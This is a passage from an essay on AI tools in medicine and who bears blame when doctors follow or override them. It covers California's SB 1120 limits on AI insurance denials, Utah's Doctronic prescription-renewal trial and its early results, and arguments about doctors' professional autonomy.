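Software makes this fear more concrete because it can store its advice, the time of the override and the doctor's reason, and a lawyer may later obtain those records. In a case about a missed bleed, for example, the patient's lawyer once had to find an expert to say that a careful doctor would have seen it, and may now also be able to show that a program marked the bleed and the doctor dismissed the mark eleven seconds later.

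Some clinicians in the experiment about treating injured children feared legal trouble if they went against the AI. It is less clear how often this fear changes what doctors do for real patients. Mastrianni and colleagues concluded that hospitals need clear policies on who is responsible when doctors use AI tools.

A record can also protect a doctor if it shows that she thought about the case. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had misread a patient's scan. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the mistake and the harm were the same. Participants may have taken the second review as a sign of care, but they were not asked why they reached their judgments.

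The abstract also mentions an earlier finding that giving jurors the AI's error rates can reduce the blame. This makes sense because a mark from a program that raises many false alarms is weaker evidence of carelessness than a mark from one that is rarely wrong. A hospital could record those rates beside each alert. When doctors take a second look only to satisfy a jury, they have less time for other patients and may not find more bleeds. A stock reason such as "will monitor" could leave a doctor worse off if they never ordered the monitoring.

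### Does the doctor carry blame without control?

Critics of the technician-executor model say it leaves doctors responsible for decisions they no longer control. This is partly true. A doctor can refuse the software's advice, but she didn't choose the alert threshold, she can't repair a fault in the program, and the hospital decides how much time she has. Blaming her for missing an error makes sense only if a careful doctor in her position could have noticed it.

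Besides suing the doctor, patients can sue hospitals for their staff's negligence and can sometimes sue manufacturers over defective products. A malpractice insurer usually pays the doctor's share, but the payment is recorded in a national database that hospitals check before giving doctors privileges, so it can still affect her career.

The complaint is strongest for opaque tools. A doctor who uses exempt software should at least have the means to check its advice. The FDA may have reviewed an opaque device, but the doctor can't check how it reached its recommendation for a particular patient. She can compare the recommendation with her own examination, and sometimes that will be enough. If it isn't, the main effect of her signature is to make her legally liable to the patient.

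Aiersilan proposes treating the doctor and the AI together as the responsible unit. This describes how they reach a decision, but a court still has to decide who pays, and a program has no money or licence to lose. Two of the essay's other suggestions are more practical. Hospitals would protect clinicians who critically override flawed recommendations, and software would prompt clinicians to justify agreeing as well as disagreeing. Doctors who depart from advice would then no longer have more paperwork than those who follow it. Justifying every decision would slow routine work, though, so the prompts suit a few serious decisions better than every drug alert.

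### California's rule for insurers

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, governs how health insurers decide whether treatment is medically necessary. An insurer may refuse to pay for treatment that a doctor has ordered if it decides the patient doesn't need it. The law forbids AI and other software to deny, delay or change care on these grounds. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make the decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and her individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software in their reviews, but the software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

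An investigation published in 2023 had already given reason to doubt that a doctor's signature would be enough. ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims that did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. Cigna disputed the report. If the 1.2-second figure is right, those doctors were acting purely as executors, even though they were formally making medical decisions.

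SB 1120 improves on a law that requires only a signature because it specifies what the reviewer must consider. But it sets no minimum time for the review, and the reviewer may work for the insurer, which saves money when it refuses care. Regulators would learn more about whether the law works by checking how often reviewers reverse the software's proposed refusals and how often patients win their appeals.

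### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

A 2024 Utah law, by contrast, lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agree not to enforce some state rules while a company tests a product. In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic if the company follows the contract, and 192 drugs for chronic conditions are eligible for renewal.

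Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the process. A patient confirms that she is in Utah, and the system reviews her prescription history and asks about her health. If her answers raise no concern, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy for $4. It refers uncertain cases to physicians. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the standard of a physician.

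In the first phase of Doctronic's trial in Utah, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every renewal, although headlines described the trial as AI prescribing without a doctor. Physicians are due to review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before the AI handles that class alone. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, one of the company's founders said that doctors were still in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work". That description fits the technician-executor model, with the doctor's approval serving as a temporary test of the software.

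A review of 250 prescriptions can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because a system with that rate would produce an error-free sample of that size about one time in twenty. At that rate, 10,000 later renewals would include about 120 serious errors. The drugs in a class may also differ in their risks, and the AI may handle the rarer drugs less well.

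Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Out of 100 requests, the AI alone would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that the physician would not have renewed as recommended. The 91% agreement rate is well below the 99.2% that Doctronic had reported from 500 urgent care cases, though urgent care is a different task. The sample was small, the physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the AI or the physician was right in the other 9% of cases.

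After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, though patients and others had mentioned round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

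Doctors objected to how the trial began as well as to its risks. Members of the state's medical licensing board learned of it from the news, and in March 2026 eleven of them asked the state to halt it. They worried about automatic renewal of drugs with side effects or dangerous interactions. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that the trial's five-member oversight board had AI specialists but no doctors. Physicians were then still reviewing every renewal, and Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

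The state has also considered whether to require that the AI have access to the health record kept by a patient's regular doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares this access with what clinicians normally know when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is sensible, since a busy doctor may approve a refill after a glance at the chart. But the record can contain a new diagnosis or a kidney test that the patient forgets to mention.

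In October 2026 Utah announced three more trials, including one in which the company August AI will renew prescriptions. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that its terms include a list of drugs graded by risk, clearer rules on liability, better links to health records, and outside evaluation. Prescribers will at first review each refill before it reaches the patient and later review refills after they have gone out, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The state has also brought in more medical expertise, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). These changes address several criticisms of the first trial.

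Federal law remains uncertain. The FDA's guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, but the agency declined to comment on Doctronic and said the matter was outside its purview. An FDA discussion paper from August 2026, which creates no new rules, considers assessing generative AI somewhat as medical schools and boards assess clinicians, first with tests of knowledge and safety and then with evidence from realistic practice. It would treat devices that act more independently as riskier, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

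California and Utah disagree less than they first appear to. California's ban applies to software that refuses or delays care, while Utah is testing software that continues a treatment a doctor has already chosen. The financial incentives also differ, since an insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses care and a company that charges for each renewal makes money when it wrongly approves one. A human check is most useful against mistakes that profit the company, so Utah should have independent reviewers keep checking a sample of approved renewals even after doctors stop authorising each one.

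### The case for professional autonomy

These laws leave open why a doctor should be free to decide. In its 2008 Declaration of Seoul, the World Medical Association said that professional autonomy benefits patients and that it is an essential principle of the profession. The benefit to patients is a much stronger reason. A doctor, unlike a patient who refuses treatment, is making a choice about somebody else's body, so she needs a reason that the patient could accept, and her professional status is not enough.

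Several reasons could justify leaving a decision to the doctor. She may know something that the guideline's writers and the software do not. She can fit the treatment to what the patient wants. She can also refuse to let an insurer or a hospital save money in ways that harm the patient. Each reason justifies only as much freedom as the doctor needs to provide that benefit. For example, a doctor who ignores the patient's wishes can't defend her choice by saying that doctors are good at respecting them.

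If patients no longer benefit from having a doctor make the final decision on some task, she loses her claim to make it. Evidence from real patients that AI alone does better would be relevant to whether that benefit remains. If the law still required her signature, she could be blamed for the software's mistakes without protecting anyone. The company or hospital that controls the software should take on the liability along with the decision, as Doctronic's insurance partly arranges.

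One objection is that it wrongs doctors to make them act against their consciences by giving treatment they believe is harmful. This is a good reason to let a doctor hand the case to someone else, but it doesn't give her the right to decide what the patient receives.

Another objection is that independent doctors protect patients against rare failures. A hundred routine overrides might do slightly more harm than good, and the next might stop a faulty program from harming a whole ward. An average over ordinary months would not include that benefit. But the hospital can check whether doctors have caught such failures, and whether a monitoring team or an emergency stop would catch them sooner. If doctors are the best safeguard, their freedom to override still benefits patients, and the hospital has to give them the time and skill to use it.

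Some patients may want a person to decide, even if the results are slightly worse. That preference deserves respect, but it supports offering those patients a doctor who decides rather than requiring one for everyone.
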